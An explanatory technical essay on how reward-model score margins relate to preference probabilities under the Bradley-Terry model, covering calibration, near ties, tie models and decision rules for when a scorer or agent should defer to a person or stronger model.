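# Reward-model margins on near-tie comparisons, and when agents should defer

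## Reward margins, near ties and deferral

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and scores how good the answer is. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and to pick the best of several answers a chatbot has drafted. The margin is the difference between two answers' scores. Many systems use it as a measure of confidence, on the assumption that the higher-scored answer is more likely to be better when the margin is wider.

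Suppose a user asks for a short poem about a goldfish, the chatbot writes two, and the reward model scores them 2.3 and 2.2. The system could return the higher-scoring poem, show the user both, pass the choice to a person or a stronger model, or ask what the poem is for. The sensible choice depends on what a margin of 0.1 means, which depends on how the reward model learned its scale.

### From preference pairs to a margin

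Reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of an answer that somebody chose and one that they rejected for the same prompt. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a chatbot. At every turn, the worker picked the more helpful and honest of two responses and could mark how strongly they preferred it. The team discarded every comparison with the weakest available preference and treated the rest as wins and losses of equal weight, so the reward model never trained on the comparisons that workers found closest.

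To get from choices to scores, training needs a rule that connects the two, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from a simple assumption. Each answer has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is e raised to the answer's score, the expression simplifies to

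P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)), where margin = score of A − score of B.

| Margin | Probability that people prefer the higher-scored answer | Expected wrong choices per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 47.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 37.8 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 26.9 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 4.7 |

On this reading, the higher-scored goldfish poem is barely more likely than the other to be preferred. The plain formula has no outcome for a tie, although some extensions do.

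During training, each pair incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human's choice. The penalty is 0.127 if the model ranks a pair correctly with a margin of 2, and 2.127 if it ranks the pair wrongly by the same margin. If people see the same two answers 100 times and choose A in 70 of them, the average penalty is lowest at a margin of 0.85, where the formula gives 70%. The argument for reading margins as probabilities is that, with enough data and capacity, the model should settle on margins that reproduce how often people choose each answer.

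A reward model's margin reflects how often people prefer one response to another, not how strongly they prefer it. If a hundred people all slightly prefer A to B, they push the margin as wide as if they all thought B was dreadful. Lambert notes that discarding the strength of a preference is common practice. Meta used preference strength in training Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 when the benefit shrank.

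### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Testing is needed to determine whether a particular model's margins can be read this way, and three different properties are easy to confuse. A hypothetical reward model might make 100 comparisons, each with one of three margins.

| Margin | Probability from the formula | Comparisons | Right | Observed accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.025 |
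| 1 | 0.731 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 30 | 27 | 0.90 | 0.053 |

Its accuracy is 70%. Its calibration is how closely the second column matches the fifth, so predictions made with 73% confidence should be correct about 73% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps between the two columns, weighting each by its share of the comparisons: 0.40 × 0.025 + 0.30 × 0.031 + 0.30 × 0.053 = 0.035.

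Real margins do not fall into such neat groups, so researchers sort the predicted probabilities into bins and compare averages within each bin, as *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) does for reward models. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating uncertainty in reward scores, also counts every comparison a second time with the answers swapped, because a 70% chance that A is preferred to B is also a 30% chance that B is preferred to A. Bai and colleagues made the same check by plotting accuracy against margin. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the formula's curve closely, while models also trained on harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. However, the test comparisons came from the same collection, from which the weakest preferences had already been removed, so the result is least informative about near ties.

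A useless confidence signal can also have a low ECE. A model that returns a margin of 0.85 on every comparison and is right in 70 of 100 has an ECE of zero. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which studies models that grade individual steps of reasoning, warns of this collapse to the average. The constant model lacks discrimination, the ability of a confidence signal to separate right decisions from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a randomly drawn right decision had a wider margin than a randomly drawn wrong one, with equal margins counting as half.

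Multiplying every score of the original model by ten produces the opposite failure just as easily. The rankings don't change, but the margins become 1, 10 and 30, and most of the probabilities rise to nearly 1.

| | Original model | Constant margin of 0.85 | Scores multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.035 | 0 | 0.19 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
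| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The Brier score in the last row is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, so it ranks the original model above the constant one, while ECE ranks the constant one higher. A distortion of scale like the one in the last column is fairly easy to correct, for instance with Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to the raw margins. Rescaling cannot fix the constant model's lack of discrimination.

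### Coverage and selective risk

The original model could leave a comparison undecided whenever the margin falls below a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it still decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those. With no threshold, coverage is 100% and risk is 30%. A threshold of 0.5 removes the 40 near ties and leaves 12 errors in 60 decisions, so coverage is 60% and risk is 20%. A threshold of 2 reduces coverage to 30% and risk to 10%. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold, and the area under it is a common summary.

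Any threshold on the constant model keeps either every case or none, so its perfect calibration does not reduce risk. The model with the inflated scores does as well as the original if the threshold is raised from 0.5 to 5. Performance here depends on how well the signal ranks cases by likely correctness, as *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) states. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) study confidence that a model expresses in words and conclude that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good selection. Calibration does make a threshold easier to choose. If the probabilities are calibrated, a threshold of 0.8 keeps the error rate among accepted cases below 20%, and choosing it doesn't require a labelled test set.

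Selective risk leaves out what happens to the undecided cases. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), lists a measure that includes them, called effective reliability, which is right answers minus wrong answers, divided by all cases. For the original model it falls as the threshold rises, from 0.40 with no threshold to 0.36 at 0.5 and 0.24 at 2. Any calibrated reward model should show some fall like this, because the Bradley-Terry formula never gives the higher-scored answer less than a 50% chance of being preferred. The model had 22 of its 40 near ties right, so withholding them helps only if a wrong choice does more harm than a right one does good, or if whoever takes over those cases gets more than 22 right.

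### Two meanings of a correct ranking

These figures depend on knowing which choices were right. Lambert uses the goldfish prompt to show how awkward that can be. He gave it to two chatbots, printed both poems and asked which was better, then compared this with asking who is president of the United States. A correct ranking of the poems is one that matches people's preferences, which differ, while a correct ranking of answers about the president matches a fact anyone can check. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction between existing benchmarks for reward models. Its own benchmark is based on accuracy because preference labels bring in the subjectivity of whoever supplied them.

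A reward model can be well calibrated to human preferences and still score factually wrong answers too highly. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often chose responses that contained dead links. On a separate test, the resulting reward model wrongly scored a polished account of US presidential elections that misstated the number of electors much higher than a reply that admitted ignorance. However, the researchers had written the misleading answer themselves, and it was probably unlike the machine-written text in the training data.

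Small margins are ambiguous in a similar way. Asked to "Name a color of the rainbow", a prompt from Malik and colleagues, a chatbot may answer "red" or "green", and a good reward model should give the two answers nearly equal scores. But the margin could also be near zero because the model's training data contained nothing like either answer, which makes its scores unreliable. Researchers call uncertainty from real disagreement or chance aleatoric, and uncertainty from a lack of relevant data epistemic. *RewardUQ* points out that methods that use the margin as their measure of uncertainty ignore the uncertainty in the scores themselves. The goldfish poems' scores of 2.3 and 2.2, for example, might each be accurate to within 0.01 or off by 2. A near tie in this sense therefore means only that the scores are close, and the two answers may not be about equally good.

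### Abstaining, deferring and asking

The source of a near tie affects what a system should do. The system can abstain by returning no choice, defer by passing the decision to a person or another model, or ask the user a clarifying question about something missing from the request. Some studies call deferral "escalation".

Wen and colleagues treat an ambiguous or incomplete query as a reason to hold back, separate from the model's confidence in its answer. If the goldfish poem is for a four-year-old, the margin between the two candidates may widen immediately, and a stronger judge could not have supplied that information. Deferral is more useful when the request is clear and another judge knows more, as with a disputed point of chemistry. When the choice is between "red" and "green", neither clarifying the request nor deferring is worth the trouble, and the system may as well pick one.

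### Where a scorer sits in an agent

The stakes change when the output is an action. An agent is a language model that completes a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands or clicking through a website. Agents use many kinds of learned scorer, including reward models and LLM judges. An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt or train to pick the better of two outputs.

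A scorer can choose among candidate actions at each turn. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose four or eight actions and a stronger model pick one for the agent to carry out. This improved accuracy by 5–10% on long tasks in a computer terminal. The selecting model returned only the position of its choice in the list, so the system had no margin to use in deciding whether to defer. The verifier in *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026) does produce scores. It gives several yes-or-no verdicts on each candidate action, and the agent executes the action with the highest average. With four verdicts per action, the margins can only be multiples of 0.25, so exact ties are likely to be common.

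A scorer can also compare whole attempts after the work is finished. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this on tasks whose results can be checked. Kwok and colleagues found that an ordinary LLM judge, which gives whole-number scores, tied on 27% of comparisons between attempts at terminal tasks. To break these ties, they average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. They then rescale the averages to run from 0 to 1 and put the difference between two attempts through the Bradley-Terry formula. Because that difference is at most 1, the resulting probability is at most 0.731, yet the verifier picked the successful attempt in as many as 78.3% of test pairs. The probabilities work for ranking attempts, which is how Kwok and colleagues use them, but an engineer who treated them as calibrated and deferred whenever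 they fell below 0.8 would defer every case.

Finally, a scorer can act as a gate on a single step. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a model receives the user's instruction, the current screen state and one proposed action, and either allows the action or blocks it as unrelated or unsafe. After a block, the agent gets a short explanation and proposes something else. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a gate that predicts an action's outcome and lets the agent proceed only if the predicted outcome is success. A gate may also hand over to a human. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists irreversible operations and confidence below a threshold among the common triggers for halting an agent and requesting human input.

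When an agent has only one action to consider, there is no second score to subtract, so a Bradley-Terry reward model can't provide a margin. Adding 5 to all the model's scores would change none of its probabilities, so a score of 2.3 on its own has no fixed meaning, and neither does a threshold of 2. A gate on a single action needs a scorer with an absolute scale. One candidate is what Lambert calls an outcome reward model, which learns from answers labelled correct or incorrect and estimates the probability that a given answer is correct.

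## What theory says about margins and correct rankings

Reading a margin as a probability depends on the penalty that training minimises. Suppose that a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that the reward model gives A a probability of q. Averaged over many people, the penalty, known as the log loss, is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

The slope of this expression as the margin widens in A's favour is q − p, so widening the margin lowers the loss when q is below p and raises it when q is above p. The loss is therefore lowest where q equals p, at a margin of log(p / (1 − p)). Statisticians call a loss with this property proper. A model that reached the minimum on every pair would be perfectly calibrated and would always rank the more popular answer first.

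However, the loss is very flat around a near tie. If 52.5% of people prefer the first goldfish poem, the best margin is 0.1 and the average loss there is 0.692. A model that ranks the poems in the wrong order, with a margin of −0.1, has an average loss of 0.697. Reversing a pair whose best margin is 2 increases the average loss about 300 times as much, so training does little to correct the order of near ties.

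No real model reaches the minimum loss on every pair, and a model can reach the lowest loss its form allows and still be miscalibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a single number x predicts a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome is always no below −1, always yes above 1, and a coin flip in between. Logistic regression has to fit one S-shaped curve to all the data. The best curve rises from about 0.19 to 0.81 between −1 and 1, where the correct probability is 0.5 throughout, so the miscalibration is worst among the coin flips.

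Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is close to calibrated if no simple adjustment of its probabilities would noticeably reduce its loss on new data. They suggest that large networks often meet this condition because a few extra layers could make the adjustment. A Bradley-Terry reward model is more constrained, because A's margin over C must equal A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. The model can learn to double every margin by doubling its scores, but if three answers score 0, 1 and 2, it can't halve both margins of 1 and leave the margin of 2 unchanged. Its overall scale can therefore be right while its small margins are too wide or too narrow.

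### Enough data

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots, is close to the setting for which statisticians designed the Bradley-Terry model. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million votes, or over 26,000 comparisons per chatbot. Reward modelling scores individual answers instead, and each answer typically appears in only one comparison. A dataset of N answers then has N/2 comparisons, but scoring each answer separately takes at least on the order of N log N.

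Fitting a separate score to each answer would be useless when each answer appears in only one comparison. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, show that if one player has beaten another and no chain of results leads back the other way, the best-fitting probability is exactly 1, which needs an infinite margin. If no chain of results connects two players in either direction, every probability fits equally well. With one comparison per answer, every training pair would therefore get an infinite margin, and the data would not constrain the margin between any other two answers.

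Reward models avoid this problem by computing scores from features that answers share, so a vote on one pair also affects the scores of other answers. Sun and colleagues prove that if the true reward is smooth enough, the predictions of a neural network working from a fixed numerical representation of each answer approach the true preference probabilities as data increase. Their bound on the error in a margin contains the factor 1 / (p(1 − p)), which is 4 when opinion is evenly split and about 101 when 99% of people agree. In this idealised setting, small margins are easier to estimate than wide ones.

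When two answers are nearly tied, it takes many votes to establish which one people prefer. A lower bound in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) implies that if the true margin is 0.1, doing so with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 324 independent votes on that pair. A reward model's training data usually includes one vote or none on a given pair, so the model depends almost entirely on what it has learned from other pairs.

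That inference can be fragile when it relies on lopsided comparisons. In an example from *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024), people prefer A to a poor answer C 99% of the time and B to C 98% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then implies that people prefer A to B 67% of the time. An error of about one percentage point in the first comparison can turn this moderate preference into a near certainty or a near tie. If the model learns 99.99% instead of 99%, the implied figure rises to 99.5%, and if it learns 98.01%, the figure drops to 50.1%.

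### Preferences that fit a single score

The logistic curve is itself an assumption. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the curve follows if the difference in quality between two answers varies randomly with a logistic distribution. Normally distributed variation would give a slightly different S-shaped curve.

A more serious restriction comes from the way margins add up. Each margin is the difference between two scores, so margins sum to zero around any cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The margin that would reproduce a choice made with probability p is its log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Xing proves that a set of scores can reproduce everyone's choices exactly only if these log odds also sum to zero around every cycle.

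This can fail even when most people choose correctly on every pair. In Xing's example, A is the best answer, B is second and C is worst. B's advantage over C is easy to spot, while A's advantage over either of them takes careful reading to see. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. These scores put A and B in a near tie with B slightly ahead, though A wins 60% of the votes between them, and collecting more votes of the same kind would not fix this.

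Votes from Chatbot Arena show a mild version of the problem. Xing took 15,001 votes between 32 chatbots, leaving out ties, and measured how much of the variation in log odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores can represent it. The share was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single score per chatbot was correct and only sampling noise created cycles. About 1 in 125 simulations produced a share as large as 4.2%. The votes pool many prompts and voters, which could create cycles without any lapse of attention, and they concern whole chatbots rather than single answers. A single score per chatbot seems to describe these votes well on average, but a distortion too small to matter for a lopsided pair can still reverse the ranking of a close one.

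### Test pairs like the training pairs

Calibration is an average over a particular mix of cases. Suppose a reward model gives its preferred answer a probability of 70% in each of 200 pairs, half about code and half about poetry. If it is right on 90 of the code pairs and 50 of the poetry pairs, it is perfectly calibrated on the mixture. But a developer who uses it only for poetry will find that it is right 50% of the time when it gives a probability of 70%.

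The mix of close and clear comparisons often changes between training and use. Bai and colleagues, for example, removed the comparisons with the weakest preferences from their data, but a system that picks between two drafts from the same chatbot will have to make many close comparisons. The log-loss argument applies to pairs drawn the same way as the training pairs, but it gives no guarantee for a subset selected later, such as the pairs with small margins.

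### Scores from different prompts

Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x. Now add a constant c(x) that depends on the prompt but is the same for all its answers:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

Adding a constant c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x does not change the margins, the Bradley-Terry probabilities or the training loss, because the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Training on comparisons within prompts therefore leaves c(x) undetermined. If a goldfish poem scores 2.3 and an explanation of photosynthesis, written for a different prompt, scores 1.5, the difference of 0.8 does not imply a 69% chance that people would prefer the poem.

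The constant a reward model adds to all its scores for a prompt can still carry information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had six reward models score 1,512 answers to 378 prompts and kept the top 30% of answers by score. People had rated the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt. This left the margins between answers to the same prompt unchanged, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers and lowered the selection's average rating by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three models trained on pairwise preferences, the drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points. Their constants evidently reflected which prompts had better answers, although the Bradley-Terry loss did not require this.

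Comparisons between answers to different prompts would fix the constants. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a longer version of the paper by Sun and colleagues, points out that the theory allows such comparisons and argues that the answers in them tend to differ more in quality, which makes them easier to label correctly.

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't affect a threshold on the margin, but other changes that preserve rankings do. Sun and colleagues note that for picking the best answer, it is enough to learn the true reward up to any increasing transformation. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 rank three answers in the same order as scores of 1, 2 and 30, but the margin between the top two answers is 1 in the first case and 28 in the second.

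### Why a margin might be small

Even when a model meets all the conditions, its output doesn't show why a margin is small. The two answers may be equally good, as "red" and "green" are when someone asks for a colour of the rainbow, or people may disagree about which is better. If half of all readers love rhyming poems and half can't stand them, a rhyming and an unrhymed poem will split the vote evenly, and the best margin is zero. More data will not widen the margin in either case, but readers care which poem they get and not which colour is named.

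Disagreement doesn't always produce a small margin. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% vote against the answer that mentions the grant, the margin that best fits the votes is 1.39 against it, even though the answer helps the other 20% enormously and barely inconveniences the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on all pairs equally often ranks answers by their average share of the vote against the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

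Their remedy is to give each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single score, so that

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tested it on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The part of the variation in quality that the answers themselves explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when the two were mixed without labels. The spread can reveal a clash of standards that a single margin hides. It does not measure the model's ignorance, and it would remain with unlimited data.

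When a margin is small because the model lacked relevant training data, adding that data would change the margin, possibly by a lot. The people who supplied the labels may also have lacked knowledge. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", where one answer is much better but the reason is difficult to see, such as a subtle error in fluent prose. Voters split evenly in both cases, and Xing proves that the cases can't be distinguished from the votes alone, though giving voters more time or help might reveal the difference.

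A model can also produce a wide margin on inputs far from its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies classifiers built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Far enough from the training data, such a network becomes a straight-line function of its input. The gaps between its outputs then grow in proportion to distance, and its confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction. Neither rescaling the outputs nor rejecting low-confidence cases catches these inputs.

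The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to a language model reading text, but a milder form of the same mechanism could. Suppose a reward model trained on answers of 100 to 300 words learned to add a point for each extra 100 words. If it extrapolated linearly, it would prefer a 1,500-word answer to a 500-word one by a margin of 10, even though its training data included no answers of either length. A rule that defers on small margins would not defer on this comparison.

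### Noise in the scores

A simple model puts numbers on the effect of ignorance. Suppose the true gap in quality between two answers is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s. The margin m is the true gap plus an independent normal error with standard deviation t. Given a positive margin, the true gap has a mean of m·s² / (s² + t²) and a standard deviation of s·t / √(s² + t²). Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that the higher-scored answer really is better:

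P(correct | m) = Φ(m·s / (t·√(s² + t²))).

| Margin | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 2 | over 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| All comparisons | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The table uses s = 1. At a margin of 2, the ranking has a 92% chance of being correct when the error is as large as the typical true gap, but only a 58% chance when the error is three times as large. Within each column, wider margins are more reliable, so a threshold on the margin would reduce errors.

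Keeping only comparisons with wide margins can lower accuracy when some pairs are noisier than others. Suppose half the comparisons involve familiar material, with t = 0.5, and half involve unfamiliar material, with t = 3. The system is right 73% of the time overall. If it keeps only the 30% of comparisons with a margin of at least 2, it is right on 70% of those, while it would have been right on 74% of the ones it sets aside. Noise makes wide margins common, so nearly nine in ten of the comparisons it keeps involve unfamiliar material.

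The formula also depends on s, the spread of true quality differences. The blog post *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) makes the general point that such conclusions are calibrated only if the assumed spread of true effects matches the real one. With t = 1 and a margin of 2, reducing s from 1 to 0.2 lowers the chance that the ranking is correct from 92% to 65%. Two drafts from the same chatbot may well differ less in quality than the answers a developer used to calibrate the margins.

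### Picking the top score from many

Systems often score many answers and look at the margin between the top two scores. Suppose 16 answers are equally good and each score is noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The top score is expected to be 1.77 and the runner-up 1.28, so the winner leads by about 0.48 on average. The integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives these values, and *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics* (Teichroew, 1956) lists them for samples of up to 20. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a margin of 0.48 into a 62% chance that people prefer the winner, but the true chance is 50%.

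The margin is more misleading if the system compares the winner with an answer it already had. If that answer is equally good and has a typical score of zero, the expected margin is 1.77, which the formula converts to 85%. Generating more drafts would widen the margin further without improving any of them.

If the answers' qualities and errors are independent and normal, the noise model's formula for P(correct | m) is the same for the top two answers as for a random pair, because the other 14 scores contain no information about which of the two is better. Setting s to zero gives 50% at every margin, as it should. The error comes from interpreting the margin on a scale meant for answers that really differ in quality.

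### Models that allow ties

Every comparison so far has had a winner, but people often decline to pick one when they have the option. In *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties*, Seymour and Hernandez (2024) asked safeguarding professionals in England which of two local areas had the higher rate of honour-based abuse. They allowed ties because judges in an earlier study had found similar areas tiring to compare. Ties made up 13.9% of the answers in one county and 26.0% in the other.

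Two extensions of the Bradley-Terry model give ties a probability of their own. Rao and Kupper proposed theirs in 1967 on the idea that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below some threshold α. With margin m = score of A − score of B,

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(α − m)),
P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(α + m)),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson's model of 1970 starts from the requirement that the odds between A and B should stay as they are in the Bradley-Terry model. It also makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. The result is

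P(A wins) = e^(m/2) / D, P(B wins) = e^(−m/2) / D, P(tie) = 2ν / D,

where D = e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2) + 2ν and ν sets how common ties are.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the Davidson and Rao-Kupper models to train language models on tied pairs. It sets their parameters so that equally good answers tie half the time, which means ν = 1 for Davidson and e^α = 3, or α ≈ 1.10, for Rao-Kupper.

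| Margin | Chance of a tie, Rao-Kupper | Chance of a tie, Davidson | A's share of untied votes, Rao-Kupper | A's share of untied votes, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.537 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.415 | 0.470 | 0.813 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.246 | 0.393 | 0.943 | 0.881 |

The last column matches the ordinary Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly. In Davidson's model, A's chance of winning divided by B's is e^m for any value of ν. In the Rao-Kupper model, the ratio is e^m · (1 + e^(α + m)) / (e^m + e^α), which is larger than e^m for any positive margin.

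The difference matters to a developer who discards ties and trains on the remaining votes. If voters behave as Davidson assumed, the remaining votes on a pair still imply the original margin. If they behave as Rao and Kupper assumed, discarding ties makes the margins of near ties look about 50% wider, so a margin of 0.1 becomes 0.15, and a margin of 1 becomes 1.47.

Both models use one tie parameter for all pairs, so the chance of a tie depends only on the margin. They would predict the same share of ties for "red" against "green" as for the rhyming poem against the unrhymed one, because both pairs would have a margin of zero, but voters would probably call a tie far more often on the colours. Butler and Whelan describe a version of Davidson's model with a separate tie parameter for each player, motivated by the finding that some chess players draw more than others of similar strength. With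 enough votes on each answer, the same approach could use how often answers tie to distinguish equal quality from divided opinion.

Papers define tie parameters on different scales, so it is worth checking the scale before borrowing a value. Butler and Whelan write Davidson's model with ν in place of 2ν. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) does the same but calls the parameter δ. On this scale, a value of 1 makes equal answers tie a third of the time instead of half. Seymour and Hernandez use δ for the Rao-Kupper threshold α. Someone who set this δ to 3, thinking it was e^α, would raise the chance of a tie between equal answers from the intended 50% to 91%.

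## When theory recommends deferring on a small margin

A calibrated margin gives the chance that the higher-scored answer is right. To decide whether to defer, a system also needs to know how bad an error would be, how much trouble deferring would cause, and how well the person or model that takes over would choose. Depending on these, decision theory can recommend either deferring or picking a poem when two goldfish poems have a margin of 0.1.

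### Chow's rule

In the simplest case, the recipient never makes a mistake. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, describes the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it, and the rule carries over to a pair of answers. Let a wrong choice cost 1, a right choice cost nothing and deferral cost c. If the higher-scored answer is right with probability p, choosing it has an expected cost of 1 − p, so deferral is cheaper whenever 1 − p is greater than c. Substituting the Bradley-Terry formula for p gives

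1 / (1 + e^(−|m|)) < 1 − c, or |m| < ln((1 − c) / c),

where |m| is the size of the margin, ignoring its sign.

| Cost of deferral, c | Defer if the probability is below | Defer if the margin is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.60 |

If the penalty for deferring is at least half the penalty for an error, the system should never defer, because a coin toss would be right half the time. Some developers train language models to say "I don't know" by rewarding right answers with +1, abstentions with 0 and wrong answers with −1. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that these rewards favour abstaining only when the chance of being right is below 50%. It also describes a variant in which abstaining earns 2t − 1, which moves the cut-off to t. A reward of 0.8 for abstaining corresponds to a cut-off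 of 90% and a deferral penalty c of 0.1.

The threshold of 2.20 is correct only if the margins are calibrated. In the noise model from the previous section, true gaps in quality have a standard deviation of 1. To have a 90% chance of being right, the system then needs a margin of 0.72 if the error in the margin has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 12.2 if the error has a standard deviation of 3. Margins of 12.2 almost never occur, so the system should defer on nearly every comparison with that much noise.

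*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. This would help the reward model that gave 70% to every pair but was right on 90% of code pairs and 50% of poetry pairs. If the penalty is 0.25 for deferring and 1 for a wrong choice, a single threshold makes the model defer on every pair, for an average penalty of 0.25. Separate thresholds let it choose on code and defer on poetry, which lowers the average penalty to (0.10 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.175.

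### Recipients who make mistakes

If the recipient has the same error rate e on every case, the penalty for deferring rises from c to c + e, and the threshold becomes ln((1 − e − c) / (e + c)). With c at 0.1, the threshold falls from 2.20 for a perfect recipient to 1.39 at an error rate of 10% and 0.85 at 20%. At 40% it reaches zero, and deferral is never worthwhile.

Recipients are usually better at some cases than others. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, study cascades, in which a cheap model handles each case first and passes some of them to an expensive one. They prove that the best rule is to defer when

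P(recipient is right) − P(first model is right) > c.

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves the version of this rule without a deferral cost. The invented figures below show how much the rule can differ from a confidence threshold.

| Comparison | Scorer is right | Recipient is right | Gain from deferring | Best action if c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
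| "Red" or "green" as a colour of the rainbow | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Choose |
| Two goldfish poems | 0.55 | 0.52 | −0.03 | Choose |
| A disputed point of chemistry | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 | Defer |
| A long multiplication | 0.97 | 0.90 | −0.07 | Choose |

Chow's rule would defer on the first three rows, where the scorer's chance of being right is below 90%. If the recipient had time for only one of the four cases, a threshold on the margin would defer the colours case, where nobody can do better, and keep the chemistry case. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argue that in medicine, too, good automation depends on estimating both the algorithm's error and the human's error for each case.

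A threshold on the first model's confidence is still optimal in some cascades. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that this is true if the first model's chance of being right ranks cases in the same order as its advantage over the recipient. This condition holds when the recipient's error rate is the same across cases, and it can also hold when that rate varies.

Their experiments used image classifiers, and the confidence signal was the probability of the most likely class, not a reward margin. When the second model had trained on photographs of everything, considering both models' confidence was little better than considering the first model's alone. When the second model had trained on all the dog photographs but only 2% or 4% of the others, a threshold on the first model's confidence did much worse than considering both, because it also sent the dog specialist photographs of other things.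 The threshold also did badly when some classes had random training labels, because both models were guessing on those classes and deferring didn't help. It also did worse when some classes were rare in training but common in testing, because the larger second model was more accurate on the rare ones.

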